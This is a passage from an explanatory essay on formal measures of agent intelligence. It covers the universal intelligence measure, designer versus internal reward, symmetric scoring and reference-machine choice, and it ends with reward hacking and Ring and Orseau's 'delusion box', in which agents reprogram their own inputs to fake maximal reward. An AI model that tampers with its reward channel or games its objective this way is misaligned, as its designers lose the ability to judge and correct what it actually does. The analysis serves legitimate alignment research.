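# Measuring an agent's intelligence against its designer's objective or its own internal reward

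## Reward, the designer's objective and the universal intelligence measure

Many researchers in artificial intelligence define intelligence as skill at achieving goals. To measure how well an agent (a person, an animal, a robot or a program) does, they usually use reward, a number that the agent receives as it acts and that is higher when things go well. An agent that collects a lot of reward in many kinds of situation counts as more intelligent than one that collects little. The best-known measure of this type is universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), which the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out at length in 2007.

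The measure assumes that each situation comes with one reward, but real agents often have two candidates. A programmer who wants a robot to find the way out of a building may reward it for entering new rooms, since robots that explore tend to find exits. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but animals feel hunger, warmth and pain rather than a tally of their descendants. We can score the robot on exits found or on new rooms entered, and the animal on offspring or on comfort, and the two scores can give very different estimates of how intelligent the agent is.

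### Agents, environments and reward

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward by trial and error. The agent is the system that chooses actions. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. It receives each action and returns an observation and a reward. This exchange repeats, and the history is the record of all observations, rewards and actions so far. A policy, written π, is a rule that turns a history into the next action, or into a probability for each possible action. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, put no limit on what π can be. It could be a learning program, a procedure that prints the digits of an irrational number regardless of its observations and rewards, or a human pressing buttons.

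Legg and Hutter's small example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. The player is the agent and the guess is its action. Whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. So the policy "always guess 1" earns 50 cents a round on average, "always guess 2" earns 25 cents, and guessing at random earns about 33. If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, "always guess 2" becomes the best policy. An agent that counts the heads would discover this and change its guess, and Legg and Hutter want this kind of adjustment to raise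 an agent's score on their measure.

The obvious score for a whole run of rounds is the total reward, but then the ranking of two agents can depend on how long the run is. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, at an average reward of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the steady agent has 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer draws level at cycle 640 and leads from then on. Which agent is better depends on how much later reward counts. Reinforcement learning usually settles this by discounting, which multiplies a reward i cycles ahead by γ^i, for some γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95 the agent in effect looks about 20 cycles ahead. But someone has to pick γ, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence with no adjustable setting.

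They therefore admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the environment itself sets the balance between early and late reward. The Two Coins Game qualifies if the prize shrinks each round, for example from 1/2 in the first to 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. The policy "always guess 1" then has an expected total reward of 1/2, "always guess 2" has 1/4, and random guessing has 1/3. This expected total is the value of the policy π in the environment μ, written V(μ, π).

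### The formula

Legg and Hutter condense definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence. The agent therefore needs a goal, and the tester needs a way to communicate it. Building the goal in would limit each agent to that one goal, and explaining it in words works for people but hardly at all for dogs. Legg and Hutter choose the method animal trainers use, rewarding some behaviours and leaving the learner to work out why. In a narrow sense the agent's goal never changes, since it always tries to get more reward, but in a broad sense the goal can be almost anything, because the reward can depend on winning a game or solving a puzzle.

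The formal definition is:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

V(μ, π) is the expected total reward just described. For each environment μ, this value is multiplied by a weight, 2^(−K(μ)), which makes simple environments count more than complicated ones. Σ_μ means that the results are added up over every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

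K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. A long string of random digits has high complexity because there is generally no program much shorter than the string that can print it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so the same performance counts roughly a thousand times as much in the simpler one.

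The environments must be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and a sum that treated them all alike would not work. This particular weighting rests on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already reward it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person answers 10, although a polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a ground for the definition. Legg and Hutter also concede that the length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language in which it is written. Changing the machine shifts every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that can be enough to reorder agents, and Legg and Hutter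 had no elegant solution. K also cannot be computed exactly, which leaves Υ as a definition to reason with and approximate.

Even so, the measure ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions earned reward scores higher because it can exploit basic regularities in almost any environment. The highest score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's incomputable theoretical agent, which weighs every computable environment consistent with its history and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use the measure in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote. They place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on its scale, but say they do not mean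 to apply the score literally.

### Where the goal sits

The formula has symbols for the agent and the environment but none for the goal. Legg and Hutter describe the goal as "implicitly defined by the environment", because the environment determines when reward arrives. Whoever specifies the environment therefore sets the goal. Genewein and colleagues define an environment as a combination of dynamics (how the world changes and what the agent perceives of it) and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens. The Two Coins Game, which rewards correct guesses, and a game with the same coins that rewards wrong ones are thus two environments, and Υ includes both.

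The universal intelligence measure tends to give little weight to goals that take a lot of describing, because the rule for giving reward is part of the program that describes the environment. A clean kitchen or a fair contract would presumably be such a goal. Genewein and colleagues say the measure's sum over environments could be limited to tasks of human interest, but warn that a strict cut-off would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. They mention a softer, probabilistic restriction as the alternative.

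The examiner also calculates the score by adding up the same reward that specifies the agent's task. Within the formula, the agent is therefore always scored on the reward it receives. The formula does not require the agent to pursue that reward, and even a policy that ignores it has a value of Υ.

The textbook *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treatment places the reward computation outside the agent because that computation defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This follows its general rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. Legg and Hutter similarly remark that an agent in full control of its own reward could simply give itself the maximum.

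But this rule draws the line between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control, which is well inside the body. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) define the agent as the decision-making entity alone and count everything else as environment, including its body if it has one. For a squirrel, the agent is something like the brain, and the rest of the squirrel is part of the environment. Their squirrel acts to maximise satiation, but they mention that one could equally consider a squirrel that maximises its survival time or reproductive success, or one that minimises pain, and a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness or positive feedback from its user. They expect the choice to matter less than one might think, since many different rewards in a rich environment would require perception, movement and other abilities. They may well be right about which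 abilities an agent develops, but its score still depends on the choice, because a measure that totals reward has to total a particular reward.

In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, a critic in the environment evaluates the agent's behaviour and sends it rewards. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call this seriously misleading for anyone who wants to relate the framework to animals. Psychologists distinguish rewards, which are objects or events such as food, from reward signals, which neurons in the brain produce. Reinforcement learning uses "reward" to mean the signal. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the environment into an external part, which is the world around the animal, and an internal part, which consists of systems inside the animal but outside the decision-maker, such as its muscles and the machinery that produces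 reward signals. All of an animal's reward signals arise in the internal part, including those that food triggers, since how rewarding food is depends on how hungry the animal is.

As Singh and colleagues note, nothing has changed formally, because reward still comes from the environment. But the relevant part of the environment is now inside the animal's head, so it no longer follows that somebody outside the agent has set the goal by specifying that environment. Singh and colleagues then introduce a separate fitness function, which assigns a number to the agent's whole life. In nature, this number would stand for reproductive success. The agent tries to maximise the reward it accumulates, while they evaluate it by its fitness. If fitness were the number of children, one could make the reward match it by giving one unit at each birth. They call the reward that leads a given agent to the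 highest expected fitness its optimal reward function, and the definition does not require this to be the matching reward.

Legg and Hutter partly recognized this. In replying to critics, they write that reward is strictly an interpretation of the environment's state, and that in humans this interpretation happens internally, as with the pain of touching something hot. They say a more accurate framework would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the environment's state and rewards the agent. They include the goal system in the environment because that is enough for their purposes. This works for ranking abstract policies, but it causes problems when measuring an animal or a trained program that already has its own goal system.

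### Goals held by the agent and goals held by a designer

The reward hypothesis, a conjecture of the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of some received number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) represents a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and proves that a reward function can express those preferences exactly when they meet five conditions. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory: the preferences must be complete, they must be free of cycles, mixing the same third outcome into both options must not change which is preferred, and any outcome ranked between two others must be exactly as good as some gamble between those two. The fifth condition is that putting the same step in front of two histories must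 scale the difference in their value by a factor, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The word "received" in the hypothesis is ambiguous. The agent might find the reward in its own observations or compute it from them, which Bowling and colleagues call the case of subjective goals. Or an outside observer might supply the reward, which they call the case of objective goals. In the objective case, the preferences belong to a designer, who has a separate stream of observations and may see more than the agent does. Silver and colleagues suggest that a human might judge the kitchen robot's cleanliness by occasional inspection. An inspector who opens the cupboards sees dirt that the robot's cameras miss, and the inspector's preferences are over what the inspector sees.

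The theorem also applies to the designer's case, so a designer with orderly preferences can always express them as a reward. But Bowling and colleagues assume that the agent receives this same reward, and they compare policies by its total. Although they distinguish the designer, who holds the goal, from the agent that pursues it, they do not consider an agent that learns from a different signal.

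### Two totals for one agent

That case needs two symbols. R_E is the designer's objective, the standard that whoever builds or selects the agent uses to judge its behaviour. For an evolved animal, fitness takes its place. R_I is the internal reward, the number that the agent tries to maximise through its own learning or planning. Legg and Hutter's setup in effect assumes that R_E = R_I.

The Two Coins Game shows what happens when they differ. Suppose the builder wants a player that guesses correctly, so R_E pays the round's prize for a right answer. Owing to a mistake in construction, the player's learning runs on an R_I that pays the same prize whenever the player says "2", whatever the coins do. It soon learns to say "2" every time. With fair coins and the shrinking prizes from before, the expected totals once each policy is in place are:

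| Policy | Total by R_E | Total by R_I |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Guess at random | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always guess 2 | 1/4 | 1 |

The finished player does worse than random guessing by the builder's standard, but perfectly by its own. Most people would side with the builder, but mainly because saying "2" takes no skill. If R_I rewarded something difficult and the player managed it, a low total by R_E would look more like a mismatch of aims than a lack of ability.

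Replacing R_E with R_I also changes what Υ measures. In the original sum, the reward function varies across environments, so a high score means that the agent can adapt to different goals. An agent with a fixed R_I has the same goal in every environment, so its score measures how well it pursues that one goal in different surroundings. This is close to the built-in goal that Legg and Hutter rejected as too limiting. The replacement also makes comparisons between agents less reliable. Υ includes environments that give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, but these raise every agent's score equally. If one agent's internal reward were at its maximum whatever it did, only that agent's score would rise.

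A weakness of scoring by R_E is that an agent that never receives R_E as a signal gets a low score for failing at a task nobody conveyed to it. Legg and Hutter describe a version of this problem in animal testing. The experimenter cannot explain the task and has to hint at it with food, so a poor result may mean that the animal could not solve the problem or only that it never understood what the problem was.

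V can be computed from either R_E or R_I, provided the totals stay bounded, so the mathematics does not determine which to use. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observe that AIXI in its original form models only agents that maximise an external reward signal, and they show how to replace the reward sum with other utility functions defined on the whole history. Anyone who uses Υ to call a particular animal or program intelligent therefore has to say first which total V uses.

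## An agent that ignores reward or seeks punishment

An agent may ignore its designer's reward or try to get as little of it as possible. Both cases are simpler to analyse than the miswired coin player, whose internal reward had little to do with its builder's. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the universal intelligence measure to negative rewards. Under a condition on how the measure weights environments, an agent that ignores reward then scores exactly 0, and one that is at all good at minimising reward scores below 0.

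### Rewards that stop at zero

In Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure, every reward lies between 0 and 1, so an agent's total is never negative and it can collect some reward without trying. They noted that even an agent that acts at random does so, because some environments give high rewards whatever it does. They rated this agent the least intelligent, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly", and did not discuss agents that try to perform badly.

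In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a version of the measure whose scores lie between 0 and 1. The lowest score belongs to a variant of AIXI that always picks the action with the lowest expected reward. Even this agent scores above 0, because one of the environments in the sum gives the maximum reward forever regardless of what the agent does. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a minimiser into a maximiser. An agent with no skill scores somewhere in between.

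Alexander and Hutter allow rewards from −1 to 1 in their version and call negative rewards punishments. They include only computable environments in which every agent has a well-defined expected total reward between −1 and 1. This excludes an environment that alternates rewards of +1 and −1 forever, because the total is not well defined.

If we subtract 1 from every reward, the range 0 to 1 becomes −1 to 0, but an agent that knew its environment perfectly would behave just as before. Alexander and Hutter mention an exception, an agent that can end the interaction. It should never leave a slot machine that pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but it should leave at once if the machine pays between −1 and 0. Alexander and Hutter instead reverse the sign of each reward, which generally does change what a well-informed agent should do. A negative reward need not hurt the agent. *An architecture for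 the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) suggests that an ape could get nothing for a reward below −1/3, one piece of fruit for a reward between −1/3 and 1/3, and two pieces for anything higher.

### Why the scores are symmetric about zero

Alexander and Hutter's argument rests on pairs of opposites. The dual of an agent π, written π̄, responds to any history as π would if every reward in that history had the opposite sign. If π repeats whatever earned it a reward, π̄ repeats whatever earned it a punishment, and it applies the same ingenuity to the task. The dual of an environment μ, written μ̄, pays −r wherever μ would pay r. If μ's behaviour depends on earlier rewards, μ̄ reads those with the opposite sign too. It follows that

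V(μ̄, π) = −V(μ, π̄)

so an agent's total in the reversed environment is minus its dual's total in the original.

The condition on the reference machine is K(μ) = K(μ̄), which means that an environment and its dual are equally complex and so have equal weight. An arbitrary programming language may not satisfy this. Reversing the rewards could take a few extra bits of code, which would lower the weight. But Alexander and Hutter show how to repair any language. Every program must now start with one of two keywords, POS or NEG, each a single bit long. After POS the rest of the program runs as it did before. After NEG it runs with every reward reversed, both in the history it reads and in the payments it makes. Each program for μ then has a partner of the same length for μ̄. (The repair also requires a way of encoding histories that lets the machine see where the program stops and the history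 starts.)

They present the keyword as removing a bias. Reinforcement learning treats positive numbers as good, but the opposite convention would be just as valid, so a program should state which one it uses. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) is the source of this technique. It describes a practical test in which the first bit of each randomly generated program determines whether to reverse the rewards.

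With equal weights, the proof is short. The score of π̄ adds up its weighted totals over all environments. Each of those totals is minus the total that π gets in the dual environment, which has the same weight. Going through all the duals covers every environment exactly once, so the sum is minus the score of π:

Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π)

An agent that ignores rewards does the same thing whether or not their signs are reversed, so it is its own dual. Its score must then equal its own negative, which means the score is 0. The agent loses in the dual environment whatever it gains by luck in the original.

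### Three agents in two environments

We can check this by hand with a small example. Environment A lasts for 1,000 rounds. In each round, going left gives a reward of +0.001 and going right gives −0.001, so an agent that always goes left earns +1 in total and one that always goes right earns −1. Environment B is the dual, with the two rewards swapped. Suppose each environment has a weight of 1/4 and there are no others.

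The first agent always goes left. The second tries left once, then stays with left if rewarded and switches to right if punished. The third, the second agent's dual, also starts by going left but then keeps to whichever direction brings punishment.

The second agent earns 1 in A. In B it loses 0.001 in the first round and gains 0.999 in the rest, a total of 0.998. Its score is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.998 = 0.4995. The third agent scores −0.4995. The last column of the table scores each agent by the aim we might presume it has, which is going left for the first, earning reward for the second and avoiding reward for the third.

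| Agent | Total in A | Total in B | Score | Absolute value | Score by presumed aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Learns to earn reward | 1 | 0.998 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |
| Learns to avoid reward | −0.998 | −1 | −0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |

These scores depend on A and B having equal weights. If A had a weight of 1/4 and B 1/8, an agent that always goes left would score 1/8 and one that always goes right would score −1/8, although neither learns anything. The scores also depend on the range of rewards. If, as in the 2007 measure, the losing direction gave a reward of 0 instead of −0.001, always going left would score 0.25, halfway between the avoider's 0.00025 and the learner's 0.49975. The three agents would rank in the same order, but the one that always goes left would appear to have modest intelligence instead of none.

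The presumed-aim column has the opposite fault. The agent that always goes left narrowly scores highest because it never has to find anything out. We infer its aim from its behaviour, and any fixed behaviour perfectly achieves the aim of behaving in exactly that way. Measures that treat the goal as a separate input have to deal with this problem.

### Whether to credit an agent with wanting punishment

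Taking the absolute value of the score is a more cautious way to allow for other aims, because it considers only maximizing and minimizing reward. In the example, the reward-avoider gets full credit, but the agent that always goes left still gets 0.

Alexander and Hutter write that if mathematical functions could have desires, we might give an agent with a negative score the benefit of the doubt, assume that it desires punishment and call it intelligent. This would fit better with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. They compare the agent to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false IQ test. Someone guessing on a 100-question test would get about 50 right and would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of getting them all wrong, so the person almost certainly knows the answers.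 They also quote Socrates, who argues in Plato's *Lesser Hippias* that an ignorant person who wants to lie will sometimes tell the truth by accident, while a wise one can lie consistently.

The argument against taking the absolute value of the score is that the measure is supposed to average performance, and an agent that consistently collects punishments performs badly. Alexander and Hutter consider both versions equally valid. The signed score measures performance, and the absolute value measures the ability to push reward consistently to an extreme, high or low.

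Whether to use the signed score or its absolute value depends on what the score is for. Someone who will use the agent as it is needs the signed score. Someone who can change the reward signal it receives may prefer the absolute value because, as Alexander and Hutter note, reversing the rewards makes a punishment-seeker as useful as its dual.

To do that, one must know that the score is negative, and there may be no general way to find out. On some asymmetric machines it is trivial, because a very simple environment that gives every agent +1 can outweigh the rest and make every score positive. But Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine on which no program can work out the sign for every agent. Nearly all the weight goes to one environment and its dual. The environment gives a reward of 0.01 and waits for the agent to enter the code of a computer program. If the agent does so, the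 environment subtracts 0.51, runs the program and gives 1 if it ever stops. The agent's total is then 0.5 if the program stops and −0.5 if it runs forever. (The dual opens with −0.01, so an agent can recognise it and enter nothing.) A method for finding the sign of any agent's score could therefore be used to determine whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved no method can do. Whether the sign is computable on some other symmetric machine is an open question.

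The absolute value also misses some capable agents. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, study agents that behave as if they had randomly chosen at the start which of several agents to be. They prove that such a mixture's score is the weighted average of its members' scores. Suppose an agent tosses a coin and then acts as our reward-earner or our reward-avoider for the whole run. Its total in every run is at least 0.998 in size, whether positive or negative, but its score is 0, so the absolute value is also 0.

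The coin-tosser is its own dual. Alexander and colleagues describe self-dual agents as caring only about extreme totals, whatever their sign, and include agents that ignore reward. They also prove that a measure of this type gives 0 to every self-dual agent if and only if it is symmetric, meaning that it always gives an agent and its dual opposite scores. A symmetric measure therefore has to give 0 to the coin-tosser. Taking the absolute value of the expected total in each environment before adding doesn't help, because the coin-tosser's expected totals in A and B are close to 0, while the agent that always goes left would now score 1/2.

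### The choice of reference machine

Symmetry fixes the weight of each environment relative to its dual, but the other relative weights still depend on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the machine can change how agents rank. Leike and Hutter prove that the effect can be extreme, and they call the score "entirely subjective".

In one of their examples, the first action leads either to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. Some machines give this environment 99.9% of the weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. The environment can be arranged so that hell follows the first action of an AIXI designed for some ordinary machine. That AIXI then scores close to the bottom on the new measure, and any agent that starts differently scores close to the top.

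The same kind of rigging can also help a poor agent. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They use an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives 0 reward forever once the agent departs from it. If the machine puts enough weight on this environment, even the best possible agent will not risk departing unless its prospects are already very poor, so it follows the policy almost exactly.

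These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them. We might require that the suspect machine can run ordinary programs with little extra length. But a machine can meet this requirement with only about 10 extra bits and still make the best agent follow the policy whenever doing so is expected to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum future reward. We might also require that an ordinary machine can imitate the suspect one with a short program, but then we would have to decide which machine counts as ordinary.

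A policy of doing nothing ignores reward, so it scores 0 on every symmetric reference machine, midway between the best agent and the worst. Alexander and colleagues therefore propose symmetry as one property a good reference machine should have. Symmetry does not determine how reward-seeking agents rank against each other, which still depends on the choice of machine. Alexander and Hutter note that one could choose a machine on which chess environments are the easiest to program, and so measure chess intelligence. They suggest that this dependence might even be a feature, since there are many kinds of intelligence.

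Some evidence suggests that ordinary choices of reference machine give sensible results. Legg and Veness built their test on BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and ran most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. The random agent scored 0, as intended. With 100,000 rounds per program, the learning agents finished in the order Legg and Veness expected, with an approximation of AIXI first. The results stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the positions of the observation and the reward. But these were small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point. The choice of reference machine is still open, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) treats a large language model as the reference machine for a different, non-interactive test.

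### A low score with two explanations

Suppose everyone agreed on a symmetric machine. Deep Blue, which scores very low on the original measure, would then score exactly 0, the same as a program that always goes left, because it chooses its moves from the position on the board and ignores reward. It does very well in an environment that rewards winning at chess, but in the dual, which rewards losing, it keeps winning and is punished. A score of 0 fairly reflects Deep Blue's inability to take up whatever goal it is given, but it is wrong as a measure of its ability, since Deep Blue could not have beaten a world chess champion by luck.

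In these examples, the environment's reward serves as the designer's objective, R_E. The punishment-seeker's internal reward, R_I, is R_E with the sign reversed, which makes its ability unusually easy to detect. An agent that scores −0.4995 in the two-environment example must be reading the rewards correctly, since any agent that ignored them would score 0.

In most mismatches, the absolute value of the score does not reveal whether an agent is capable. Suppose a designer scores dishwashing robots by the number of plates they clean. One robot's R_I rewards it for mapping the house, and it does this very well. Another has a broken arm and sits in the kitchen. Neither washes any plates, so both score 0 by R_E, and taking the absolute value changes nothing. Showing that the first robot is capable would require evidence other than the plate count, such as the accuracy of its map.

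## An agent that controls its own reward

The mapping robot and the robot with the broken arm both score 0 when the designer counts plates. We could tell them apart by scoring each on its own internal reward, R_I. Legg and Hutter considered putting reward inside the agent when they replied to critics of their assumption that an environment limits its total reward. The critics thought this unrealistic, since there is no reason the universe should have such a limit. But an agent in full control of its reward could always give itself the maximum, and Legg and Hutter write that their framework "would become meaningless". They suggest that the human equivalent might be taking drugs.

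Their more accurate framework avoids this by using a separate goal system, which puts the reward outside the agent's control. The limit on total reward then applies to the goal system instead of the universe. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a similar arrangement. Its utility function is external to both the agent and the environment, and it scores the whole sequence of world states. The function defines the problem that the agent's designer has to solve, and the agent need not represent it.

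That utility function is a form of R_E. In an animal, the goal system would be the machinery in its head that produces reward signals, and those signals would be R_I. So even with a separate goal system, we have to decide whose goal system to use, and nothing so far limits what that system may reward.

### The internally scored measure

To score agents by internal reward, we replace the environment's reward with R_I and leave the rest of the formula alone:

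Υ_I(π, R_I) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_I(μ, π)

V_I(μ, π) is the expected total of R_I when policy π acts in environment μ, and this total must still not exceed 1. The score now depends on both the policy and the internal reward, since two agents can behave identically but have different internal rewards.

Suppose an agent's internal reward is always as high as the measure allows. The reward cannot be 1 in every round, because the total would grow without limit. For this reason, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) excludes an environment that gives a constant reward forever. But rewards that shrink like the prizes in the Two Coins Game add up to 1. The agent then has V_I = 1 in every environment, so its score is the sum of all the weights, the highest the formula allows, and it can get this score by doing nothing. Even AIXI cannot reach that score on the original measure, which includes environments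 that never give any reward.

The size of the internal reward also affects the score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calculates a policy's value by counting how often it takes each action in each state (with later occasions discounted), multiplying each count by the reward for that action, and adding the results. Halving every reward therefore halves the value of every policy. The agent's score falls by half, even though the best policy is the same and the agent has no reason to act differently.

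Other changes have a similar effect. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists changes to a reward function that leave behaviour the same. One is potential shaping, which adds a bonus to the reward when the agent enters certain states and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. For a given starting state, this changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

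Five players of the Two Coins Game illustrate what happens to the ranking. The coins are fair, the prizes shrink as before, and a player may now stay silent, but silence never wins.

| Player | What R_I pays | Total by R_E | Total by R_I | Share of the best possible R_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 1 | The prize for a correct guess | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Always guesses 1 | Half the prize for a correct guess | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
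| Guesses at random | The prize for a correct guess | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Stays silent | The prize every round, whatever happens | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stays silent | The prize for staying silent | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two silent players rank first by R_I. The random guesser also beats one of the players that always guess 1, although no player can guess better than that one.

### Dividing by the best attainable total

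Dividing V_I by the most that any policy could earn from the same internal reward in the same environment removes the effect of scale, so in the last column of the table both players that always guess 1 score 1 and the random guesser scores 2/3. But the silent players still score 1.

We could also subtract the worst attainable total before dividing, so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. This cancels any fixed amount that potential shaping adds. But the player with the constant reward would then have no score, because its best and worst totals are equal and we would be dividing 0 by 0. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward function trivial if every policy has the same value under it. The measure could exclude agents with trivial rewards.

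The last player in the table would pass this test. Its reward is not trivial, since it loses the prize if it speaks, and it always earns the maximum. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that a reward of this kind exists for any policy in any environment. The reward is 0 for every action the policy might take in a given state and −1 for every other action. The policy always gets a total of 0, which is the highest possible, so it is optimal. If the policy never chooses at random, it is the only optimal one. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, but the same construction works for the environments in Υ because an internal reward can depend on the whole history.

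Every agent, however inept, therefore has some possible internal reward that would give it a perfect score. The silent player, if rewarded for staying silent, would outscore AIXI, which loses some reward while learning what each environment rewards. The program that always goes left had the same advantage when we scored it by its presumed aim.

A defender of internal scoring could reply that we should use the reward an agent really has, and that few agents have a reward for exactly what they would do anyway. This is fair, but we then need to know what the agent's reward is. If we can't read it from the agent's code, we have to infer it from behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* lists finding the reward that a natural system optimises as one use for it. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about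 optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. For agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomness, they offer a way around this by observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Even if we knew every agent's reward, someone could still build the silent player on purpose.

Admitting only agents whose internal reward broadly agrees with the designer's objective would not rule out conflicts between the two. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. When every policy is allowed, including randomised ones, any non-trivial R_I and R_E are hackable unless they rank all policies identically. The disagreement may be harmless, since it may involve behaviour the agent is unlikely to discover. In the paper's example, a robot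 learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

### Restricting the measure to rewards from the environment

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard describes agents more generally than Legg and Hutter do. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) gives each agent a utility function that assigns a number to its history so far. Hibbard notes that the universal intelligence measure covers only agents whose utility at each step is the reward they have just received from the environment. He says this avoids favouring agents that "simply have high utility function values". The restriction removes the silent players' advantage, because the environment does not reward their silence.

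This also leaves out the kind of agent Hibbard recommends. He thinks a utility function made of environmental rewards cannot express ethical preferences, and suggests combining AIXI's way of learning about the world with a different utility function. We could still put such an agent in Legg and Hutter's environments and add up the rewards, but it would have no reason to pursue them, so its low score would be ambiguous in the same way as Deep Blue's.

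The restriction works only if the agent cannot tamper with the environment's reward. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, compares the usual assumption in reinforcement learning to billiards, where the balls move as the table allows but do not change it. Under this assumption, the reward must be "external and outside the control of the agent". Roff adds that as AI systems become more powerful, they may be able to reshape their rewards as well as their environments.

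### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, work out what several kinds of agent would do if they could alter their own inputs. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world, and a "delusion box", which can turn any observation from the inner environment into any other before it reaches the agent. The agent writes the program that the box runs, so each of its actions has two parts, an instruction for the box and an ordinary action in the inner environment. At the start, the box passes everything on unchanged.

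The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider the box as probable as their arguments require. They think something like the box is likely in practice, because a real agent will have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings and might, for example, reprogram the hardware that delivers its reward. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

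Ring and Orseau compare four agents, modelled on AIXI, that differ only in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to different points in the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is the reward signal, which is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box but the agent does not use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once P is above 1/(2 − r). An agent with r = 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that there is one, while an agent with r = 0.9 may wait until it is about 91% sure.

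The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, which it can do only once. Each step of delay halves that value. The agent will use the box if it can fake those observations faster than it can produce them by acting. If faking takes 3 steps and really reaching the goal takes 10, it will use the box when it thinks the probability that a box exists is above 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128.

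The prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The inner environment may be complicated, and the agent would make many mistakes while learning to predict it. It would make fewer while learning that it has a box. It can then stop observing the world and program the box to produce an easily predictable sequence.

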